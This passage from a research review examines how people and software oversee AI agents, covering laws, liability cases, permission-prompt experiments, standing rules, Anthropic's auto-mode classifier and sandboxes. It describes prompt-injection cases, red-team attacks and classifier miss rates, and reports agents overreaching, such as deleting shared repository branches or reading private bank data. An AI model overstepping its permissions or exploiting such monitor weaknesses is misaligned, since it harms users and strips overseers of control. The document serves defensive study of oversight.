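Most of the agents described so far would fall outside these articles, because booking appointments or editing a website's code is not usually a high-risk use under the Act, even if the agent can delete valuable files. But Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to any agent that handles personal data. It requires firms to limit that data to what is necessary for their purpose, a rule similar to least privilege. A clinic in the EU would therefore have to justify letting an appointment assistant read doctors' letters.

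In the United States, NIST's work on agents is guidance. It does not by itself bind private firms, though a contract can require them to follow it.

| NIST project | Stage | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of access tokens | Final, September 2026 | How agencies and cloud providers should issue, check and revoke tokens |
| Agent identity and authorisation | Still seeking comments | How to identify agents, delegate access and trace their actions to a person |
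| Security controls for AI systems | Planned for completion in 2027 | Separate sets of controls for single agents and groups of agents |

The token guidelines that NIST (2026) announced deal most directly with thefts like those at Drift. Jadhav (2026) describes them as recommendations in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The third project's completion date comes from a January plan, NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026).

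The identity project began with the February paper by Booth and colleagues, which received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST followed it in October with a blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), but the project's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". The project is meant to produce a practical guide with worked examples. It will initially cover agents that firms run in their own systems, and exclude agents from untrusted outsiders and those that individuals use. The first stage might therefore help a large clinic chain but not a physiotherapist who works alone.

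Most of these rules and guidelines are unfinished or very new, so it is too early to tell whether they improve calibration. The White House's 2019 instruction on bots' identities is a discouraging precedent, because two years later most of the surveyed programmes still had not given their bots separate identities. The instruction may nevertheless have helped, since fewer programmes might have used separate identities without it.

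A rule that requires human oversight could lead firms to add prompts that people approve without reading. Regulators would learn more about whether the oversight works by planting harmless test errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch than by checking whether someone clicked "approve".

The EU's delay gives researchers a chance to test the law. They could record the access and supervision of agents that screen job applicants before and after the duties begin, and compare them with agents in the same firms that do office work outside the high-risk list. If the Act improves calibration, firms should supervise the recruitment agents more closely, and reviewers should catch a larger share of the agents' errors. If firms only add paperwork, that share should stay the same.

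### Who bears the loss

When an agent makes a mistake in dealing with an outsider, the firm that deployed it will often have to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for what appeared there. The decision does not bind other courts.

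American contract law has a similar rule. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, automated programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. If the clinic's assistant orders ten treatment tables instead of one, the clinic can't escape the contract merely because nobody approved the order. It may have other defences, for example if the seller should have noticed the mistake.

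The US rule for consumers' bank payments was written with people in mind. If a consumer gives someone her bank card and that person spends more than she allowed, she generally bears the loss until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. It is unclear whether courts would treat an AI agent like that person. If they did, a user could be liable for payments she had forbidden in the agent's settings, because the bank could not have known about the limit.

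A firm may recover some of its loss from the supplier, depending on their contract, but suppliers commonly limit how much they will pay. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for harm such as injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, so it would not reimburse a clinic whose agent paid the wrong invoice.

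After the Drift breach, Cloudflare accepted responsibility towards its own customers for the tools it had chosen. That gives Cloudflare a reason to limit what such tools can access, but it does not give the supplier the same reason to protect the tokens it holds. Suppose a supplier has 700 customers, each of which would lose $50,000 if attackers stole its tokens, and the chance of such a theft is 1% a year. Preventing the theft would save the customers an average of $350,000 a year in total. If their contracts limit the supplier's total payments to $5 million, prevention would save the supplier an average of only $50,000 a year in compensation. Unless the supplier also expects to lose business, it would not spend $200,000 a year on prevention, even though its customers would together save more than that.

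## Whether clearer prompts and standing rules help

Rules that require human oversight do little good if the person overseeing an agent approves nearly everything. Anthropic's testers let through more than six in seven dangerous commands, and the prompts may be part of the reason. A permission prompt usually shows one step of a long task and leaves the user to remember the rest. Some designers want to give users the facts they need to judge that step, while others want to ask users once, before the agent starts, and apply their answers as standing rules.

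### Showing what an action would complete

Suppose a user asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is wrong only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

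*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval screen for such cases, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Software outside the agent records each action and tracks which files the agent used to make other files. When the agent asks to send report.csv, the screen displays the user's original instruction and the exact file and recipient. It also shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the two recorded events that support this. It doesn't indicate whether the action breaks the instruction, so the user still has to compare the two.

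Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three simpler prompts with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each interface. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six legitimate requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 seconds |
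| The exact details as well, such as file and recipient | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of every step | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged as a ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. People made 27 fewer unsafe approvals with the full log than with the short description, and ten fewer with the ledger than with the log. They also refused more legitimate requests as the prompts got longer, but that increase was much smaller than the drop in unsafe approvals, so they weren't just refusing everything.

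The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They had not registered the analysis in advance. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved the same number of requests, seven of 30, with the ledger as with the log. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

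People also have to interpret the facts correctly. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some participants who missed hidden defects had seen evidence of them but misread it. In a study with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways to summarise a web agent's work. Participants found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. That fits the ledger's approach of stating what the action would do instead of how the agent got there.

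Interrupting people with a warning also helped most when they could easily verify the warning. In Li and colleagues' experiment with compromised agents, replacing a general notice with interrupting alerts raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task.

Half of the requests in the ledger study were harmful, far more than a user would normally meet. When harmful requests are rare, longer prompts may cost more than they save. Under the earlier assumptions, one request in 500 is harmful, a harmful action costs $500, and a user's time costs a dollar a minute. If the volunteers' error rates held, replacing the short description with the ledger would prevent another 31 cents of harm per request and cost another 28 cents of time. It would also add about 94 wrongful refusals for each extra harmful request it stopped.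 If each wrongful refusal cost more than about 46 cents, the ledger would cost more than it saved. It would still be worth using for actions where a mistake could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

The volunteers saw correct statements about each file's history, which a real system would have to work out. In a separate test, the monitoring software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A user who relied on the ledger might approve the violations the software missed with more confidence than they would without it. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice when the summary is wrong.

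The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. Two AI models were each tested in 120 runs containing hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent. Blocking cut the number of runs with harmful effects from 52 to six for one model and from 58 to seven for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Standing rules should spare people from judging each request. When she has time to think, a physiotherapist could decide that her software assistant may never delete a message. She then wouldn't have to notice a deletion request between patients.

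In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, errands and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 necessary for the tasks and seven that were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

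One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten, including all the overreach, for the participant to decide. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model passes on doubtful actions | Own standing rules |
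|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when shown | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action and 14.5 points less than those helped by the model. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

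The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" rules and ten were "allow" rules. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions to participants, who approved 133. Another 15 went through under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31.

It is less clear why the rule-writers approved so much of what they were shown. Their 66.8% approval rate is not directly comparable with the other groups' rates, because they saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for that category. Someone who never wanted an agent to read private messages would have blocked it in advance, so their refusal would not be counted. But this difference can't explain the whole gap. Even if the rule-writers would have refused all 46 overreach actions that their rules settled, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% in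 the group that was asked about every action.

Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, to bring its size closer to that of the other groups. That doesn't seem to have caused the result either. Among the participants recruited earlier, 16 of whom wrote rules, the rules group still blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that approved every action.

Some of the overreach was mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. All 31 rule-writers who were asked allowed that call, and many users would welcome it. Without that action, the rule-writers still approved 61% of the overreach they saw, compared with 32% in the group asked to approve every action. Rule-writers also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions even though they had answered "never" to a matching example before the task began. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details,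 or felt that writing rules had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't separate these explanations.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable because the categories were broad. Someone who said "never" to all four categories would have stopped all seven overreach actions but also six of the 11 necessary ones. A spending limit wouldn't have helped, because the airport ride the user wanted cost $35, more than either the lounge pass or the unwanted $12 insurance. A rule would have to refer to the purpose of the payment or the company receiving it to separate the wanted payment from the others.

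For private information, by contrast, both actions were overreach, so a rule of "never" would not have blocked any legitimate actions in this experiment. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They didn't know what would come up that day, and may have wanted to keep the option open. Yan suggests that interfaces show people examples of what each rule would cover and how often "ask" would interrupt them.

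The group helped by the model provides a small test of the argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) that people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts. The people who saw ten prompts approved slightly more of the overreach than those who saw 18. The session may have been too short to tire anyone, so fewer prompts could still help over a whole working day. But the result suggests that removing harmless prompts isn't enough to make people refuse overreach.

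### Narrower rules

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tried to make rules specific enough to be useful. Their system, ConLeash, builds rules from people's answers to prompts. When an agent tries to search a folder for prices, for example, the user can allow all later searches in that folder without a prompt. A search of the whole computer would still trigger a new one. With an ordinary "always allow" button, the user would have approved both kinds of search.

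In a 16-person experiment, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary buttons. ConLeash let 41.9% of the agent's actions through without a prompt because they fell within a limit the user had already approved. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

These results show that people will use narrower rules and that such rules reduce the number of prompts. They don't show that people made safer decisions, because Li and colleagues did not report how often participants approved an unsafe action when ConLeash prompted them about it. Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, in which 291 of 1,435 actions went beyond what the developer had previously allowed. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291. But going beyond an earlier permission isn't necessarily harmful, and each detection leads to another prompt.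 If people answered those prompts as Yan's rule-writers did, they would approve about two thirds of the detected actions that were overreach.

ConLeash also lets people state a prohibition in their own words, such as never sending a tax form to anyone. The software then blocks the action even if the user's other permissions would allow it. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote, but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". It also can't yet handle time limits such as "allow for today".

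Prohibitions like these avoid the weakness of Yan's "ask" rules, because nobody has to recognise the bad request later. But users have to think of the danger in advance. Participants in the experiment had to write a prohibition in each of three tasks, so the results can't show how many would have thought of one unprompted.

### When to ask during a task

People who prefer to review an agent's work must still decide when to do it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of saving time. An early mistake can spoil all the later work if the user checks only at the end, but checking every step may take as long as doing the task without the agent.

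They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the final result looked wrong, most people went back to the beginning, looked through the steps until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The model adds up the time this would take for each possible checking schedule. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i. If her next check comes after step j, the expected time is

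T(i, j) = C + P × T*(j) + Σ Qₘ × [Dₘ + Fₘ + Rₘ + T*(m − 1)].

C is the time the check takes, and P is the probability that every step since the last check is right. If every step is right, only the time to finish from step j remains, written T*(j), assuming she schedules later checks as well as possible. The sum covers the cases where at least one step is wrong. Qₘ is the probability that step m, between i + 1 and j, is the first mistake. In that case she spends Dₘ finding it and Fₘ explaining the correction, and the agent spends Rₘ redoing steps m to j. T*(m − 1) is the time to finish from the last correct step. The program works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

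In Zhou and colleagues' shopping task, the agent had eight steps and got each one right 87.5% of the time, so it had a 34% chance of getting all eight right. Each step took 20 seconds to redo. If the agent got the first step wrong, redoing the work would take 160 seconds after a check at the end, but 80 seconds after a check at step four. More reliable agents need fewer checks, so a schedule of checks based on these success rates would interrupt their users too often.

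Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people to supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's schedule and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Thirty-nine people preferred the scheduled checks. The saving was about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower.

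These averages come from trials in which the agent made a mistake. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of tasks would have no mistakes, and the extra checks would only add time to those tasks. But first mistakes are more likely to come early, when checking helps most. The net saving in ordinary use could therefore be larger or smaller than 13.5%.

The model also assumes that people recognise a mistake when they check. In the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials, even though they knew to look for errors. The model also counts only time, so it treats every mistake as one that can be fixed by having the agent redo the work. That works for an unpaid shopping cart, but an email to a patient needs a check before the agent sends it, even if the agent is nearly always right. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for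 such actions but did not test them.

### Keeping reviewers alert

A well-designed prompt works only if someone reads it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list ways to keep reviewers attentive. Firms could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, divide long supervision into shifts, or have reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. They could also plant known errors in the agent's work and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues draw these ideas from research on other kinds of work and did not test them on people who supervise agents. They also warn that firms could misuse records of reviewers' attention to judge their performance.

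Planted errors have the most evidence behind them, mainly from experiments in which people search images. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when they appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%. Harmful requests from an agent may be even rarer.

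Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. In a block of 250 ordinary images, 10% contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 images and told them after each one whether it had contained a T. For about half of the students, 25 of the added images contained a T, and for the rest all 50 did. False alarms stayed rare. A later experiment suggested that the added images helped by making Ts seem more common, not by providing feedback.

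The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. Students who had to look for two different letters improved most on the one that appeared more often in the extra images. If people who review agents' work respond the same way, planting commands that delete a whole computer might teach them to spot such commands but not a file with the wrong invoice rows. Firms would have to plant realistic examples of the mistakes they care about. Many countries require airports to plant images of fictitious weapons in baggage scans, but *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make them less effective.

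Chen and Howe got less encouraging results. They compared having two people check each image with having one person check it and using the time saved to add images with known targets. The added images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from those without. The comparison was demanding because a second reader also helps. Only 14 people did the initial searches.

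A reviewer can catch more harmful requests by refusing more of everything. A meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found that people are mainly less willing to report a target when targets are rare, with no consistent change in how well they recognise one. Planted errors may therefore make reviewers more willing to refuse again, and some of the extra refusals will be wrong.

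Firms would also need to plant a lot of errors to copy these experiments. When all of Becker and colleagues' extra images contained a target, the share of images with a target rose from 10% to 25%. If almost all of an agent's real requests are safe, a firm would have to add about one harmful-looking request for every three real ones to reach the same share. Firms could add a few a month to measure how alert reviewers are, but that might not make them more alert. According to Chen and Howe, the effect of a short burst of frequent targets fades within a few dozen images.

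Several simpler remedies have failed in image searches, where people miss targets more often when they are rare. Becker and colleagues cite studies in which making people wait before answering, or showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at, did not solve this problem. Recording people on video improved their searching overall but did not reduce the extra misses caused by rarity. Having a second person check the images has had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven changes one research team tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. A five-second countdown before people can click "approve" therefore can't be relied on to help, although reading a command differs from searching an image.

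The evidence for breaks and rotation is weaker. The earlier brain-scan study found that attention to security warnings recovered after a period without them, so a break might help. But it didn't measure whether people then refused dangerous requests more often. A firm could test this cheaply by planting the same harmless test errors before and after breaks of different lengths.

### Fewer prompts or fewer unsafe approvals

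Designers often present a drop in prompts as a gain in safety, but the two need separate measurements.

| Change | Unsafe actions | Prompts or time |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the user's instruction and a full log to prompts | Approvals fell from 55.0% to 32.5% | Decisions took more than twice as long |
| Arranging the same facts as a ledger | Approvals fell to 24.2%, possibly by chance | Decisions took about five seconds less than with the log |
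| Broad rules written by users | More overreach went through | About 40% fewer prompts, with no reliable saving in total time |
| Narrower rules built from earlier answers | Effect on people's approvals unknown | 41.9% of actions needed no prompt |
| Scheduled checks during a task | Effect on unsafe approvals unknown | 13.5% less time on tasks that contained a mistake |
| Planted test errors | People found more rare targets in images, but no test with agents | Extra requests to review |

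Keeping people involved works best when they are shown much more about far fewer actions. At the ledger's 33 seconds per decision, ten prompts a day would take less than six minutes, but 100 would take 55 minutes. Users could reduce the number of prompts without relying on "ask" rules by forbidding actions that their tasks never need and allowing routine ones within narrow limits. The physiotherapist could forbid her assistant to delete mail, let it confirm appointments with existing patients, and require a detailed prompt only before it sends an attachment.

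## Whether automated reviewers and sandboxes decide better

A user can spend half a minute reading a detailed prompt and still approve the wrong action. Software can take over some of this work in two ways. An automated reviewer judges each action and allows or blocks it. A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent's actions can reach, without judging the actions themselves.

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while its automated reviewer blocked 89%. But in real projects, a reviewer also has to allow safe actions and recognise overreach that looks like ordinary work.

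### How auto mode handles an action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code on her own computer. The agent instead tries to delete branches from the repository she shares with colleagues. Anthropic gives this as an example of what auto mode should block. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, an action goes through these steps:

1. The software applies the developer's standing rules, except that auto mode ignores allow rules that would permit almost anything, such as one for every Python command.
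2. If no rule applies, the software allows actions that only read data and edits to files in the project folder, with a few exceptions.
3. It sends almost everything else, including this deletion, to the classifier, a separate AI model that serves as the automated reviewer.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way or asks the developer.
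5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer gets permission prompts again. When she approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's actions. In the March 2026 design, it did not receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and websites the agent had read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent's arguments could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the contents so that hidden instructions could not reach it. Without this material, the classifier may be unable to determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

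Users can override most blocks by clearly asking for the action. Anthropic explains that a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite shared history, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. A few prohibitions hold whatever the user says. The built-in one forbids sending sensitive data to outside destinations, and users and firms can add more. The user can still get around these by switching out of auto mode or running the command herself.

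According to Anthropic, the software asks a person, rather than the classifier, to approve the most destructive deletions, such as erasing a user's whole home folder. Since September, it has refused the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so users lose some of these questions as well as the prompts. This matters if they were relying on the agent to say when it was unsure.

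### When auto mode became the default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview that users had to choose. It became the default in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Sessions that now start in auto mode |
|---|---|
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | Interactive sessions that reach Claude through other cloud providers |
| 28 September | Sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, including Enterprise |
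| Late October (announced on the 22nd) | New sessions in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

Enterprise customers therefore had about six weeks longer than other users. Their administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in manual mode. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default in the other Claude apps.

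Vonk (2026) had already chosen auto mode for his own work. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, he points out that a default also applies to people who have never thought about it. The October change could affect a physiotherapist who uses a Claude app for her email, but the safety data Anthropic published with the announcement cover only Claude Code.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting records from a live database. Of the flagged manual sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that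 the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind. If the safety system flagged 1% of both, it would find 63 harmful manual sessions and 24 harmful auto mode sessions. If it instead flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, it would find 63 and 72, and auto mode would look slightly worse than manual approval. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each kind it flagged, or how many flagged sessions it examined.

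Users had also chosen their own mode. Early adopters of auto mode may have been more experienced or may have kept it away from valuable systems, and either would make it look safer. But auto mode sessions may also run longer, giving the agent more chances to do harm. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more code changes, since the keen users who chose it may already have been more productive.

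Many users had written broad allow rules, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from actions that nobody reviewed. The study therefore compares auto mode with manual approval as people actually use it. That comparison is the relevant one for choosing a default, but it is less useful for judging how auto mode compares with a developer who reads every prompt.

Anthropic could settle much of this by randomly assigning new users to one of the two defaults and examining a random sample of their sessions. If serious unrequested harm occurred in one manual session in 1,000 and auto mode halved that rate, about 47,000 sessions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for people to read, but a model could screen them and experts could check the ones it flagged and a sample of the rest.

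### Misses and wrongful refusals

The classifier checks an action in up to two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If the first check would block the action, the model reasons about it before deciding. In March, Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases of overreach.

| | Safe actions blocked | Overreach missed |
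|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check makes the reviewer miss more harmful actions, but the reviewer may be unusable without it. If one action in 500 is harmful, as in the earlier examples, 10,000 actions include 20 harmful ones. The first check alone would stop about 19 of them and wrongly block about 850 safe actions. With both checks, the reviewer would stop about 17 and wrongly block 40. Few developers would put up with 800 more interruptions to stop two more harmful actions. A wrongful block also disrupts work less than it would if it ended the session, because the agent usually finds another way.

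The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is much safer than running the agent without permission prompts, but arguably less safe than carefully checking every action.

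In later tests, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That figure includes attacks Anthropic had used to make the improvements, so attacks it had not used are a better test. On those, the classifier caught about half of what it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of what it had previously caught. At those rates, if it had originally missed 12 of 100 attacks, it would now miss about eight. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer and most harmful actions are mistakes.

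Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious content could take over an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without permission prompts or a reviewer, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of this result. The results for Codex, OpenAI's agent, are better evidence that a reviewer helps. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19% of the time when it had full access and 5.8% of the time when its automated reviewer was on. OpenAI updated that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

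A fixed set of attacks also can't include everything an attacker might try. *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?*, an article by the technology consultancy Convective, reports that an outside security researcher got past auto mode in August 2026 and ran code on the computer.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, as it did in the tester experiment, and it published all of the favourable comparisons itself. Outside companies ran some of the tests, which makes the results more credible, and Anthropic also published the unflattering 17% figure. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the comparison of real sessions, which is the evidence closest to ordinary use.

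### Predicting what the user would choose

Auto mode applies the same built-in rules to every user who doesn't change them. A reviewer could instead learn what each user tends to allow. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. They could allow or refuse each item, either permanently or for that occasion only.

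The researchers then built a model to predict the "always" and "never" answers. It combined a language model, which used the person's earlier decisions and some facts about her, with the kind of method that recommends films by finding people with similar tastes.

| What the model had to go on | Share of requests it decided | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier decisions by the user | 100% | 66.9% |
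| The user's earlier decisions | 100% | 85.1% |
| The same, but deciding only when highly confident | 25.9% | 94.4% |

About 69% of the answers in the test were "always", so a program that approved everything would have agreed with users slightly more often than the model did in the first result. Giving the model a few earlier decisions raised agreement to 77.7%. Even at 85.1% agreement, the model approved about 15% of the requests that users wanted to refuse permanently.

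A model that decides only when it is highly confident makes fewer errors but leaves most requests to the user. Out of 100 requests, it would decide 26, with one or two mistakes. The test also excluded answers that applied to a single occasion. These made up more than half of the answers about data the tools needed, so the model's accuracy applies only to cases where people had already made up their minds.

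A model can also agree with the user and still make a bad decision. When participants believed that unneeded data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A model that learned from those answers would repeat the mistake without giving the user another chance to notice it. It could also spread mistakes between users. Wu and colleagues found that their model tended to follow the recommendation based on similar people even when it was wrong.

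Copying users' decisions makes sense when they reflect real differences in taste, such as whether to share a music history, because each person is the best judge of her own preference. It makes much less sense for dangerous actions, since a model that perfectly imitated Anthropic's testers would approve most dangerous commands. Designers who want to learn from users' decisions should use those made with enough information and time, rather than every click on "approve".

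### When more prompts make a reviewer less safe

A reviewer, human or automated, could also pass doubtful actions to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models what happens when that person gets tired. In one version, she catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Her catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. For request number n, it is

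c(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − 25)).

The invented example below applies this formula to 100 actions, ten of them dangerous. It assumes that an automated filter picks which actions to show her, that the dangerous ones are evenly spaced among them, and that all actions she isn't shown go ahead.

| Actions she sees | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions she stops | Dangerous actions that go ahead |
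|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 30 | 8 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

If the reviewer sees only five actions, the filter lets most of the dangerous ones through without her seeing them, but if she sees all 100, she becomes too tired to stop many of the dangerous ones that arrive late. The paper's own simulation, on 125 deliberately difficult actions, shows the same pattern. With a capacity of 25, showing the reviewer 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while showing her all of them let 57% through.

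This result comes from a simulation without human participants and, as the paper acknowledges, follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Yan's experiment can't confirm that assumption. People who saw ten prompts in that experiment refused no more overreach than those who saw 18, which fits the model because it predicts no difference below 25 prompts, but would also fit if fatigue didn't matter.

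The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is especially generous. If she instead caught 17% of dangerous actions in her first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did, she would stop 1.4 dangerous actions out of ten when she saw 30 requests and 1.1 when she saw all 100. Showing her fewer requests would still help, but only slightly. It is safer for software to block the risky actions than to ask such a reviewer about them.

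### What a sandbox can prevent

A sandbox works even if nobody recognises that an action is dangerous. An agent that can't access a folder can't delete the files in it, whether the agent misunderstood the task or a malicious website took control of the agent. Convective therefore argues that a classifier is a filter and shouldn't be a firm's security boundary.

An automated reviewer stops some harmful actions, while a sandbox reduces the loss (L in the earlier decision rule) from those that go ahead. In the earlier example, a reviewer that catches 83% of harmful actions reduces the expected loss from $1 per action to 17 cents. A sandbox that prevents 90% of the damage reduces it to 10 cents on its own, and the two together could reduce it to 1.7 cents. The combined figure assumes that the reviewer is no worse at spotting harm the sandbox can't contain than at spotting other harm, which may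 be too optimistic.

| Possible harm | Automated reviewer | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes files outside the project | Blocks it if it recognises the danger | Prevents it if the agent has no access to those files |
| The agent overwrites the only copy of a draft in the project | Auto mode normally allows such edits without a check | Can't prevent it if the agent needs to edit the draft |
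| The agent emails a record to the wrong patient | May notice that the recipient doesn't fit the instructions | Can't distinguish it from a correct email |

Anthropic lets edits within the project skip the classifier because developers can review them with version control, which records each change. A user who doesn't use version control has less protection than this design assumes.

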